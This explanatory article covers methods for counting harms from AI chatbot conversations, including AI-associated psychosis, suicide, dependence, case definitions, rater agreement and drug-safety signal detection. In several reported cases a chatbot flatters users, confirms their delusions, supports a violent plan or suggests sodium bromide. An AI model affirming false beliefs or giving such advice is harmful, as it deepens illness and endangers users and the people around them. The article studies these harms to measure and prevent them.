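# Counting harms from conversations with AI chatbots

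## What is being counted and why it is hard

Conversational harm is an injury to a person's mind, body, relationships or livelihood that arises in or through written or spoken conversation with an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Most of what is known about it comes from forum posts, news stories, lawsuits and support groups. A researcher can easily count these accounts but can't tell from them how common the harm is, because they cover only the harms that somebody noticed, connected with a chatbot and made public, and nobody knows what share of all harms that is.

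### Kinds of harm

AI-associated psychosis, which many writers shorten to "AI psychosis", means psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen in connection with chatbot use. The term is descriptive, not a diagnosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, relay the case of a man with no earlier psychiatric diagnosis who began by using ChatGPT for his son's school assignment. Over three weeks he became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula, and he stopped sleeping and eating properly.

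Suicide and self-harm make up a second group. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes news reports of people, often teenagers, who killed themselves after confiding in a chatbot, in many cases over thousands of messages. Some families have sued, alleging that the products lacked adequate safeguards.

Emotional dependence means that a user relies on a chatbot for comfort or company so heavily that the rest of their life suffers, typically because they withdraw from other people. Researchers have written more about it than about delusions. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) collected 119 articles, of which 36 dealt mainly with dependence and seven with AI psychosis.

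Eating disorders can worsen when a chatbot gives advice on dieting or weight to someone who is already ill. Diel and colleagues have no separate category for eating disorders. In the accounts, lost jobs and broken relationships usually result from something else, most often a delusion that relatives and employers could not talk the person out of.

These kinds of harm overlap, which makes them hard to count. A man who develops a delusion and loses his job and then his marriage over it could be one case or three, depending on the case definition, the written criteria for whether a report counts. The person harmed may never have used a chatbot. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite press accounts of domestic abuse and stalking by deluded users, and of a man who allegedly killed his mother and then himself.

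It also matters whether researchers count injuries or bad replies, because a bad reply may injure nobody and a conversation that began harmlessly can lead to a serious injury. Diel and colleagues separate harms to people from safety failures in what a chatbot writes, such as false statements or sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users whatever they say).

### From a count to a rate

To measure how common something is, researchers divide the number of cases (the numerator) by the number of people, hours or conversations among which those cases arose (the denominator).

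Take an invented town in which 10,000 people use a chatbot all year. On January 1, 20 of them have delusions connected with it. During the year another 30 develop such delusions for the first time. Prevalence is the share of a population that has a condition at a given time or during a stated period, so here it is 0.2% on January 1 and 0.5% for the year as a whole. Incidence is the number of new cases in a population over a stated period: 30 in the year, or 0.3% of users. (Strictly, one should divide by the 9,980 people who were well at the start, but the result hardly changes.)

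All three percentages are correct, and a newspaper could report any of them as the town's rate of chatbot delusions. Other denominators give different figures. If the town has 50,000 residents, the new cases amount to 0.06% of them. If the users held two million conversations in the year, there were 15 new cases per million conversations. The count also depends on how long the condition lasts. When most people recover within weeks, a survey on a single day finds few cases even if many people fall ill over the year.

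A researcher working from public accounts knows neither the numerator nor the denominator of the rate of harm. For example, 300 accounts would represent 300 cases if every case became public, but 300,000 if only one in a thousand did, and the researcher couldn't tell which from the accounts. The true number could also be lower than 300, because several accounts may describe the same person and some may describe an illness that would have occurred without the chatbot.

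In two public databases, the number of entries was a poor guide to the number of cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched both for US conversations about suicide or self-harm in which a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. In a monitor of news reports run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, they found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three incidents remained, with four people harmed. The AI Incident Database, also built from news reports, had 12 matching entries for the same year, but the estimated number of harms in them was between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of those harms came from two entries that were not about individuals. One reported OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other reported an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote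 harm.

### Three factors in every count

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents mixes at least three things: how much people use the systems, how often use leads to harm, and how likely it is that someone observes and reports the harm. As a product:

recorded reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance that a harm is reported

Exposure is the amount of chatbot use during which the harm could have occurred, measured in people, hours or conversations. The first two factors must use the same unit, and duplicate and mistaken reports must be removed first.

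Suppose the number of reports doubles from one year to the next. The table shows four ways this could happen, all with invented figures.

| | Users in the year | Harms per 10,000 users | Harms in total | Share reported | Recorded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 1 | 10,000 | 3% | 300 |
| Second year, twice the users | 200 million | 1 | 20,000 | 3% | 600 |
| Second year, twice the harm per user | 100 million | 2 | 20,000 | 3% | 600 |
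| Second year, twice the reporting | 100 million | 1 | 10,000 | 6% | 600 |
| Second year, all three change | 300 million | 0.5 | 15,000 | 4% | 600 |

A researcher who sees only the last column cannot tell these second years apart, yet they call for different responses. If harm per user has doubled, something about the chatbots or the people using them has probably changed for the worse. Harm to users has not changed in the case where reporting has doubled; a well-known newspaper may have run a story that led other families to come forward. In the bottom row, harm per user has halved, but the number of people harmed has risen by half.

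Good figures for exposure would help, but they would still leave two unknowns. The chance of a report is probably the harder one to estimate, because it depends on several steps. Epidemiologists use the term ascertainment for the process by which cases are noticed and recorded. If someone notices that the person is unwell in half of all cases, suspects the chatbot in a fifth of those, and says so in public in a tenth of those, and the researcher finds half of these public reports, then one harm in 200 reaches the collection, and 300 reports represent 60,000 harms. These fractions are invented too, and a modest change in each would change the total a lot.

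Both rates in the formula are averages over very different people. If the newest users are younger or lonelier than the earlier ones, harm per user can rise even if the software doesn't change. The chance of a report also differs by kind of harm. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news reports contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse ones. A suicide that leads to a lawsuit is far more likely to enter such a database than a year of growing isolation, so the mix of harms in the researcher's 300 accounts is a poor estimate of the mix among users.

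### How the question arose

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In August 2023 Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a professor of psychiatry at Aarhus University in Denmark, published an editorial in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* suggesting that chatbots could be risky for people prone to delusions. He says in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* that the idea began as a gut feeling after he had tried the programs himself. Users, and even more often their relatives, then began writing to him about experiences that seemed to fit the idea.

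The press took up the subject in 2025. In August, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on a 56-year-old man with a history of mental illness who believed that people around him were conspiring against him. ChatGPT, which he called "Bobby", appears to have confirmed his suspicions, and the case ended in deaths. Journalists also described users who claimed to be messiahs or to have made contact with a conscious being. People who had been through such episodes, and their families, formed support groups online. Olisaeloka and colleagues argue that the existence of these groups suggests the problem extends beyond the reported cases. That seems right, but the groups' existence is not enough to estimate how many cases go unreported.

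Østergaard told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" of a causal link but that his opinion was "quite uninteresting" until someone had tested it. He asked for clinical case reports, interviews with patients, and experiments with volunteers. Case reports have since begun to appear. In one from the United States, a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother, and chat logs showed that the chatbot had assured her she was not crazy. This work could help establish whether and how chatbots cause delusions, but it does not measure how often they do.

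The first figures appeared in late 2025. In October OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This measures distress among users, not harm done by the chatbot. Danish researchers, including Østergaard, then searched psychiatric records and found 38 patients with documented harmful effects of chatbot use. In 2026 Mengesha and colleagues combined OpenAI's percentages with usage data. By their estimate, US users had about four million conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The same paper also reports the four people harmed in the US that year according to the OECD monitor. The figures differ so much partly because one counts conversations and the other counts people who were physically harmed, and partly because almost none of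 those conversations would make the news.

### How many people use chatbots

While the stories accumulated, chatbot use was growing about as fast as that of any consumer product on record. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and roughly 850 million by December 2025, according to figures assembled by Mengesha and colleagues. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reported about 1.2 billion in early December 2026. Reports of harm could therefore have risen more than eightfold in under three years with no change in how dangerous ChatGPT was or how readily people reported harm.

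Google announced in August 2026 that its Gemini app had more than 1 billion monthly users (*More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month*). Character.AI, the largest service for talking with invented characters, had only 45 million monthly users in 2025, but it is popular with teenagers, who are involved in most of the best-known suicide cases.

These numbers can't be meaningfully added together, because Google counts people who open the app in a month, a looser measure than OpenAI's weekly count, and many people use more than one chatbot. Someone who asks for a recipe on Sundays also counts the same as someone who talks to a chatbot through the night, although the press accounts of delusions mostly involve long and intensive use. The totals still give a sense of scale. Among 1.2 billion weekly users, 300 cases would be one person in four million, and 300,000 would be one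 in 4,000.

There are five main views on how to do the counting, and some researchers hold more than one of them.

- Public reports can raise an alarm but cannot give a rate, a position close to that of Diel and colleagues, who call such cases "neither population-representative nor causal" but credit them with drawing the attention of clinicians and regulators.
- Changes over time deserve more trust than totals, as Mengesha and colleagues argue, because a bias that stays the same from year to year cancels out when one year is compared with the next.
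- Analysts can work out rough rates from indirect reports if they state their assumptions, as epidemiologists do when they estimate the size of groups that no register lists.
- The place to count is in the companies' own conversation records, which is how OpenAI produced its weekly estimates.
- The place to count is among patients and in population surveys, an approach that Østergaard and other Danish researchers have begun with psychiatric records.

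## Deciding what counts as a case

Each of the five ways of counting requires a case definition. No definition of AI-associated psychosis or chatbot addiction is generally accepted, so most teams write their own.

### The parts of a case definition

Suppose many guests fall ill after a wedding. Investigators might count as a case any guest (person) who ate at the reception (exposure) and had vomiting or diarrhea (outcome) within three days (time), unless they were already ill when they arrived (exclusion). Without the time limit, the investigators would also count stomach upsets from the following month.

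*Outbreak and Case Definitions*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, lists person, place, time and clinical features as the standard parts of a case definition. People use chatbots everywhere, so a definition of conversational harm depends less on place and more on exposure. The guide recommends a common definition so that investigators can compare cases within an outbreak and sometimes between outbreaks.

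Investigators rarely have equally good evidence about everyone, so case definitions often have grades. CDC's *Lesson 1*, part of an introductory epidemiology course, uses measles as an example. A person with a fever and a rash might be a suspected, probable or confirmed case, depending on the evidence. Some agencies write "possible" instead of "suspected".

The Brighton Collaboration, an international network of vaccine-safety experts, has worked out this kind of grading in detail for injuries that might follow vaccination. *Neonatal seizures*, its definition for seizures in newborns, makes level 1 ("definite") highly specific. Specificity is the share of non-cases that a test, classifier or search correctly leaves out. Strict criteria usually lower sensitivity, the share of true cases that it finds. The definition therefore adds level 2 ("probable") and level 3 ("possible"), which catch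 more of the real seizures but also wrongly include more events that aren't seizures.

These levels grade how certain the investigators can be, not how ill the patient is. A newborn with a very severe event belongs in level 2 or 3 if something other than epilepsy could reasonably explain it. Under *Neurodevelopmental delay*, another Brighton definition, a severely delayed child can get a lower level because the right staff and procedures were not available. Both working groups tell investigators to record severity separately. *Chorioamnionitis*, the Brighton definition for an infection of the membranes around the fetus, notes that a woman who does not meet the criteria may still need medical care.

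It also makes sense to separate certainty from severity when classifying chatbot cases. A suicide that researchers know only from one anonymous post is a possible case, however terrible it is. A delusion that lasted a week and did little damage could be a confirmed case if a psychiatrist examined the person and the chat logs survive. A researcher who mixes certainty with severity will give the top grade to the most shocking stories, which are not necessarily the best documented.

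### Competing definitions of AI-associated psychosis

In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) use one of the widest definitions, which includes the onset or worsening of any adverse psychological or psychiatric symptoms after intense or prolonged use of generative AI. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, object that this includes people who are not psychotic. Someone with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps worse has not lost touch with reality, and often knows that the worry is a symptom.

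Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, use a much stricter definition. They count only "AI-associated delusions", meaning persistent false beliefs that a user and a chatbot build together through sustained interaction. They exclude general emotional harm and excessive trust in the chatbot.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) classified patient records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They counted a case as AI psychosis only if the notes described chatbot use that made the patient's psychosis worse. Patients with delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use went into a separate category, as did psychotic patients who used a chatbot for something neutral, such as finding recipes.

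Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous have proposed sorting cases by the role that the chatbot plays. Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, explains the four roles in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026):

- Catalyst: the chatbot triggers psychotic symptoms in a person with no history of psychotic illness. Torous considers this the truest form of AI psychosis, very rare and very hard to prove from media reports.
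- Amplifier: the chatbot makes an existing illness worse. Torous imagines a patient who is managing well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them awake at night and away from other people.
- Coauthor: the chatbot and the user develop a story over time that encourages the user to do something dangerous. In 2021 a British teenager entered the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill the queen, after a chatbot had supported his idea that he was an assassin.
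- Object: the delusion is about the chatbot. A person who is developing schizophrenia may decide that it has supernatural powers, and would probably go on to develop the illness without it.

One patient can fit several roles, because the roles describe different things. Catalyst and amplifier depend on the patient's history, coauthor on what happened in the conversation, and object on the content of the belief. For example, a man with no earlier illness might become convinced, over months of conversation, that his chatbot is a god who wants him to leave his family. He would fit every role except amplifier. If raters must choose one role, the totals depend partly on how they choose when several fit. Bergson and colleagues put 18 of their 28 patients under amplifier, six under object, three under catalyst and none under coauthor, and one patient fitted no role. The lack of patients under coauthor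 is weak evidence that such cases are rare, since clinicians' notes probably seldom record how a conversation developed.

Small differences in wording also affect which cases count. Torous requires that a catalyst case have no history of psychotic illness, whereas the Vanderbilt team required a "previously healthy" person. The 26-year-old woman who believed that she could communicate with her dead brother meets Torous's criterion but not Vanderbilt's. She had never been psychotic, but *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports that she had diagnoses of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and was taking a stimulant. Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, 24 had had outpatient treatment before, which may help explain why only three counted as catalyst cases even though 17 were in their first psychotic episode.

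*Digital Adverse Events* proposes organizing the subject around a broader category than psychosis. A digital adverse event is any unintended negative outcome in a person's thinking, emotions, behavior, relationships or mental health that is associated in time with the use of a digital system, particularly a chatbot. Emotional dependence and social withdrawal count, as do delusions. As with adverse events in drug safety, an event can be counted without showing that the exposure caused it. The paper describes each event along five axes: the kind of experience or behavior involved, the presumed mechanism, the severity, the user's vulnerability and the features of the system.

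The scheme rightly gives severity its own axis, but none of its five axes covers the strength of the evidence, so a rumor and a hospital record could receive the same description. Most public accounts also contain too little information for anyone to judge the mechanism.

### Is it a distinct condition?

*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) presents arguments for and against recognizing AI-associated psychosis as a separate clinical entity. A recognized name might prompt doctors to ask about chatbot use and help researchers agree on criteria. The reported symptoms also differ somewhat from those of established psychotic disorders. Hallucinations are rare, and some patients willingly let the chatbot make their decisions, whereas people with schizophrenia who feel controlled from outside typically experience the control as an intrusion.

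On the other hand, existing diagnoses such as acute and transient psychotic disorder may already cover many of the cases. The label also implies that the chatbot caused the illness, when it may only have supplied the theme. Publicity could change the condition if people begin to interpret their experiences through a label they saw online.

Nielsen and Osler oppose a new category more firmly. Delusions have long reflected the technology of their time. In a case published in 1810, James Tilly Matthews believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. The content of a delusion also isn't a good guide to the illness. People with schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease can all believe that the neighbors are spying on them, but they may need different treatments.

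The main question is whether a machine that replies is different in kind from a loom or a television. Au Yeung and colleagues think it arguably is, because the chatbot helps to elaborate the delusion. There is too little evidence to decide, and researchers interpret the same kind of account differently. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, see a resemblance to schizophrenia, partly because patients withdraw from other people. Au Yeung and colleagues think the withdrawal looks different, since these patients socialize intensely with the chatbot.

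Clinicians interested in digital tools mostly dislike the term "AI psychosis" but take the problem seriously. In JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, from early 2026, about 62% of respondents chose "misleading, but concerning", and about 9% chose "overblown".

Researchers can count cases without settling this dispute. The Brighton definition of seizures, for example, works even though seizures have many causes. But researchers do need wording that different teams apply in the same way. In August 2026, Au Yeung and colleagues called for a standard working definition to be developed, ideally through a Delphi process, in which a panel answers several rounds of questionnaires and sees the group's answers between rounds.

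### Reliance and addiction

Dependence raises a different difficulty because heavy use is not in itself an injury. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* that chatbot addiction has no consensus definition and that most researchers borrow from behavioral addictions such as gambling or gaming. One widely used scheme has six components: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood, takes more and more time to have the same effect, causes distress when it stops, conflicts with the rest of life, and returns after attempts to cut down.

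Two definitions of gaming disorder could also be adapted to set a threshold for chatbots. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, requires at least five of nine criteria within 12 months for internet gaming disorder. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 lists three core features, typically over 12 months: poor control over gaming, giving it priority over other interests and activities, and continuing despite the harm. The two adapted definitions would not necessarily identify the same people.

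Shen and colleagues identified three patterns of addiction in 334 Reddit entries: escapist role-play, artificial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which users can't stop asking questions. Critics argue that there is too little evidence of real impairment to call this addiction. Some entries describe conflict and relapse, which partly answers the critics. But the researchers had searched for posts about addiction, so they could not tell how many heavy users come to harm.

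Emotional dependence, or reliance, is a looser idea than addiction because it need not involve compulsion. To count it, researchers would have to specify the damage to the rest of the person's life, such as lost sleep, work or human contact. Without that requirement, the count would include ordinary attachment. Nielsen and Osler suggest that attachment may be an appropriate response to products that companies designed to create it.

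### How well raters agree

Researchers test whether people apply a definition in the same way by having two raters code the same accounts independently. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) did this at King's College London with 185 accounts that a support group had collected. Clinicians marked each feature as "present", "possibly mentioned", "not mentioned" or "explicitly absent", and a third rater settled disagreements.

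On delusions the paired raters gave the same answer for 70.8% of the accounts. Some of those matches would have happened by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would match if each kept their own overall mix of answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For delusions, kappa was 0.52, which implies chance agreement of about 39% and puts the raters roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

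| Feature in the King's College accounts | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 100% | 1.00 |
| Loss of sleep | 93.5% | 0.80 |
| Admission to hospital | 89.2% | 0.74 |
| Delusions | 70.8% | 0.52 |
| First presentation of a new mental illness | 74.1% | 0.35 |
| Recovery | 77.8% | 0.35 |
| Harm to others | 93.5% | 0.27 |

Raters generally agreed more on concrete events, such as a hospital admission, than on clinical judgments. Morrin and colleagues suggest that the short accounts did not always describe how firmly the person held a belief. Nielsen and Osler point out that the usual definition of a delusion, a fixed belief that contrary evidence does not change, also makes it hard to separate delusions from some religious or conspiratorial beliefs. Some of the disagreement may be less serious than it looks, because ordinary kappa counts a split between "present" and "possibly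 mentioned" as a complete mismatch.

The low agreement on first presentation is a bigger problem for the four-role typology, because raters can't separate catalysts from amplifiers unless they can tell whether an illness is new. The King's College clinicians agreed on that only a little more often than chance would predict.

Harm to others and loss of sleep had the same percentage agreement but very different kappas. When a feature is rare, two raters can agree on nearly every account just by marking it absent. Suppose each rater marks 20 of 1,000 posts as describing violence, but only five of those posts are the same. They agree on those five and on the 965 that neither marked, which is 97% of the posts. Kappa is only 0.23, because they would have agreed on about 96% if each had picked 20 posts at random. If each had marked 500 posts, with the same 97% agreement, kappa would be 0.94.

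In the King's College study, the raters agreed 93.5% of the time on whether an account involved harm to others, which means they disagreed on 12 of the 185 accounts. The final tally had only five accounts of such harm. With so few cases, changing a couple of codes would also change kappa substantially.

At Vanderbilt, raters agreed 86.1% of the time when they sorted patients into AI psychosis, AI-related delusions and neutral use, and 83.3% of the time on the four roles. Bergson and colleagues don't report kappa. If each rater used the categories in about the same proportions as the final tallies, kappa would be roughly 0.8 for the sorting and 0.7 for the roles. That is better than the King's College figure for delusions, but the task was easier because every patient had already been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, so the raters did not have to decide who was psychotic.

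### A graded definition, tried on three posts

A definition of AI-associated psychosis with Brighton-style grades could look like this:

- Person: anyone who has used an AI chatbot. Researchers count people whom a deluded user injures separately.
- Exposure: conversations on at least three days in the month before the symptoms began or worsened. Heavy use is not necessary, since only 42 of the 185 King's College accounts mentioned it.
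- Outcome: new or clearly worse delusions, hallucinations or disorganized thinking, together with distress or with damage to work, relationships or self-care.
- Time and connection: the change came during chatbot use or within 30 days after it stopped. In addition, either the symptoms appeared in the conversations or they grew as chatbot use displaced sleep and company.
- Exclusions: delusions about AI in someone who has not used a chatbot, role-play that the user recognizes as fiction, unusual ideas that the person can still question, and symptoms that poisoning, intoxication or a physical illness fully explains.

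The limits of three days and 30 days are arbitrary, but every team has to use the same ones. Pierre and colleagues mention a published case of a patient who developed psychosis from sodium bromide taken at a chatbot's suggestion. The exclusion for poisoning would remove this case, but the patient suffered a conversational harm and belongs in a count of dangerous advice.

| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
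| Confirmed | A clinician examined the person and recorded the symptoms, and chat logs show the conversations and their dates |
| Probable | A detailed account meets every criterion, and the writer reports a clinician's diagnosis or a second witness supports the account |
| Possible | An account describes the symptoms and the chatbot use, but a detail such as the timing is unclear or nothing else supports it |
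| Insufficient information | The account is too thin to judge either the symptoms or the chatbot use |
| Not a case | The person fails a criterion or meets an exclusion |

The "insufficient information" category has a precedent in newborn screening. *Case Definitions for Conditions Identified by Newborn Screening Public Health Surveillance* added an "incomplete" category so that screening programs would notice babies who still needed tests. Even in a "confirmed" case, deciding whether the chatbot caused the illness requires a separate judgment.

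In the first of three invented posts, a man writes that he talked with a chatbot most nights in April and May and became certain that it had chosen him to publish a theory that would end all wars. He slept three hours a night and lost his job. Hospital doctors told him he had had a psychotic episode, and he has since recovered. His account meets every criterion and includes a diagnosis, but no one has seen the hospital's records, so he is a probable case. A discharge letter and chat logs could make him a confirmed one. He doesn't say whether he had been ill before, so a rater can't tell whether the chatbot was a catalyst or an amplifier.

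In another post, a woman writes that her brother believes God speaks to him through a chatbot. He has left his wife, and the police have arrested him for threatening a neighbor. He refuses to see a doctor. She doesn't know when he began using the chatbot, and she has heard that he stopped taking psychiatric medication in January. This is the most serious of the three stories, but it is only a possible case, because his symptoms may have returned before he began using the chatbot. A statement from his wife about the dates might raise the grade.

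The last post is from a woman who believes that her chatbot is conscious and talks to it every evening. She is not a case, because she works, sleeps well and sees her friends, and she has read the arguments against her view and admits that she could be wrong. A hurried rater might include her, since belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme among the King's College accounts with delusions, appearing in 46% of them. But most people with the belief are not ill. In a YouGov poll from July 2026, which Au Yeung and colleagues cite, roughly 10% to 20% of US adults thought that AI systems were already conscious. Counting all of them would mean tens of millions of cases in the United States.

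### Broad or narrow

The argument for a broad definition is that serious harm often begins as something mild. A researcher who counts only people with a hospital diagnosis will miss someone who has so far only stopped sleeping and begun to avoid friends, when help might do the most good. The researcher will also miss people who never see a doctor. Au Yeung and colleagues also worry that focusing on psychosis will hide other problems, such as a chatbot giving endless reassurance to someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

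The argument for a narrow definition is that it lets others check the cases and compare them with cases elsewhere. Torous complains in the Harvard Gazette interview that people now apply the label whenever AI is involved, so the stories of people whom a chatbot may really have made psychotic get "drowned out".

Arithmetic supports him when true cases are rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 posts describe real cases. A broad search that finds 90% of them and wrongly includes 2% of the other posts yields 90 real cases and about 2,000 false ones. A narrow search that finds half of the real cases and wrongly includes one in 2,000 of the other posts yields about 50 of each. The broad search is better if someone will read every result and offer help, but its raw total is useless as a count of real cases.

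The choice of definition can change a published figure many times over. From the same Vanderbilt records, a researcher could report three patients (catalyst cases only), 28 (all patients in whom chatbot use had worsened psychosis) or 56 (adding those with delusions about AI but no documented use). Grading cases as confirmed, probable or possible reduces the need to choose, because a team can collect reports broadly and publish each grade separately. Outbreak investigators often start with a loose definition and tighten it as they learn more. A team that does this with chatbot harms has to recode its older reports under the new definition, or the number of cases will appear to fall when the definition changes.

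## The view that public reports can raise an alarm but cannot give a rate

Medicine has the longest experience of collecting reports of suspected harm. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm after they reach the market, relies heavily on spontaneous reports, which are unsolicited accounts from patients, relatives, clinicians or companies. Drug-safety specialists use these reports to discover dangers, but not to calculate how common those dangers are. On this view, researchers should treat public accounts of harm from chatbot conversations the same way.

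### What reports are good for

Reports can reveal a harm that nobody was looking for. Before regulators approve a drug, its maker typically tests it on a few thousand people at most. If a reaction affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 people has only about a one-in-four chance of including a single case. Once a million people take the drug, about a hundred will have the reaction, and reports from a few alert doctors may be enough to raise the alarm. In 1961 a short letter from an Australian obstetrician to *The Lancet* helped reveal that thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects.

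Reports are also cheap. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched a new database in March 2026, it said its old systems had handled about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to run. That is roughly six dollars a report, not counting the time people spend writing them.

Chatbots reached the public without anything like a drug trial, so early accounts from users matter more. In Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2025), Frances and Ramos wrote that they knew of no systematic monitoring of chatbot harms, and they proposed drug regulation as a template.

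The common objection to calculating a rate is that both the number of cases and the amount of use are unknown. In guidance on its earlier drug database, the FDA warns about missing, duplicate and coincidental reports. Anyone opening the new database must first accept a disclaimer, quoted by the law firm Reed Smith, that the FDA also lacks information about how often people use each product.

Researchers have tried to measure under-reporting for drugs, but their estimates vary too widely to turn a count of reports into a reliable total. *The Adverse Drug Reactions from Patient Reports in Social Media Project* quotes an estimate that no more than 5% of serious reactions are reported. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* cites French estimates that between 78% and 99% of reactions went unreported from 1997 to 2002. With 300 reports, the French range would imply anything from about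 1,400 to 30,000 reactions. The range is this wide even though France had an official reporting system that doctors knew about, and there is no comparable estimate for chatbots.

### From a single report to a warning

Suppose a woman tells a drug company that her father began to hear voices a week after he started a new sleeping pill. The European Medicines Agency's edition of an international standard, *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), requires a valid report to have an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and at least one adverse event. The woman doesn't have to show that the pill caused the voices. If any of these four is missing, the company should try to get it.

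The company also checks whether the reaction is serious and whether the pill's label already mentions it. Death, a hospital stay and lasting disability count as serious, and developing a dependency can too. Reports that are urgent under national rules must reach the regulator within 15 days.

Staff then code the report by translating it into standard terms. They record "Dad hears people talking in the walls" as an auditory hallucination in MedDRA, an international dictionary of medical terms, and replace the drug's brand name with a code for its active ingredient. Otherwise a computer would treat "hearing voices" and "auditory hallucinations" as two different problems.

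The next step is to remove duplicates, because the father's doctor may have reported the same episode. News stories about chatbots also contain duplicates. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) found 71 news articles on psychiatric harm, but these described only 36 separate cases. The paper gives suicide as the outcome in 35 of 61 "cases" with full information on severity. Since there were only 36 separate cases, the 61 must be articles, and a death that several newspapers covered is counted several times.

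After the duplicates are removed, software searches for signals, which are patterns that suggest a new harm and warrant investigation. A signal is typically a product and a reaction that appear together more often than expected.

Experts then read the individual reports behind the signal. Many use the Naranjo scale, which has ten questions, such as whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, whether something else could explain it and whether there is objective evidence of it. They rate the drug a definite cause if the total score is 9 or more, a probable cause if it is 5 to 8, a possible cause if it is 1 to 4 and a doubtful cause if it is 0 or less.

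If the suspicion survives, researchers test it in a follow-up study, for instance by comparing medical records of people who took the pill with those of similar people who did not. They use the reports only to decide what to study. The study can give a rate because the researchers know how many people are in each group.

### Finding a signal without knowing how many people use the product

Signal detection compares reports with other reports, so it doesn't need the number of users. If hallucinations make up a much larger share of reports about one sleeping pill than of reports about other drugs, that pill deserves a closer look. Statisticians call this imbalance disproportionality.

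The table applies the idea to an invented registry with 2,000 reports about chatbots.

| | Reports of delusions | Reports of other harms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | a = 60 | b = 340 | 400 |
| All other chatbots | c = 80 | d = 1,520 | 1,600 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of delusions among reports about Chatbot A by their share among reports about the other chatbots:

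PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 15% ÷ 5% = 3

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c) = (60 × 1,520) ÷ (340 × 80) ≈ 3.4

The two ratios are close when the harm makes up a small part of all reports. The 95% confidence interval for the ROR runs from about 2.4 to 4.8, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. One common rule flags a pair for review when there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2, and a chi-squared test, which checks whether an imbalance could be due to chance, gives at least 4. Chatbot A easily meets these criteria, with a chi-squared value of about 49.

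A PRR of 3 does not show that Chatbot A's users are three times as likely to become deluded. Suppose Chatbot A has 100 million users and the others have 20 million between them. Then there are 0.6 reports of delusions per million users of Chatbot A and four per million users of the others. The PRR is still 3 because Chatbot A's users send in very few reports of any other kind.

The ratio can also change even if the number of delusions stays the same. If the maker of Chatbot A fixes a fault that had led to 200 of the reports about other harms, delusions rise from 15% to 30% of the chatbot's reports, and the PRR doubles to 6.

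The method needs reports of many harms and many products. If a registry collects only reports of delusions, b and d are both zero, so the PRR is always 1 (100% ÷ 100%) and the ROR is undefined (zero divided by zero). If a registry covers only one chatbot, the table has no second row to compare with the first.

A registry that covers only chatbots can also miss a risk they all share. If delusions make up 10% of the reports about each chatbot, every PRR is 1 and no alarm sounds, even if all of them are dangerous. Drug databases largely avoid this problem because they include thousands of unrelated medicines. To find a harm that chatbots share, a registry would also have to include other products, such as social media and video games.

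### The Human Line Project's reports

The closest thing to a drug-safety database for chatbots is a web form run by the Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal. The 185 King's College accounts came from this form. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the group received 137 responses from people describing their own experience and 100 from people describing someone else's. Morrin and colleagues, who published their analysis in September 2026, screened out duplicates, empty forms and responses with too little detail. That left 185 of the 237 responses, 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand. Parents, siblings, children and partners wrote most of the second-hand accounts.

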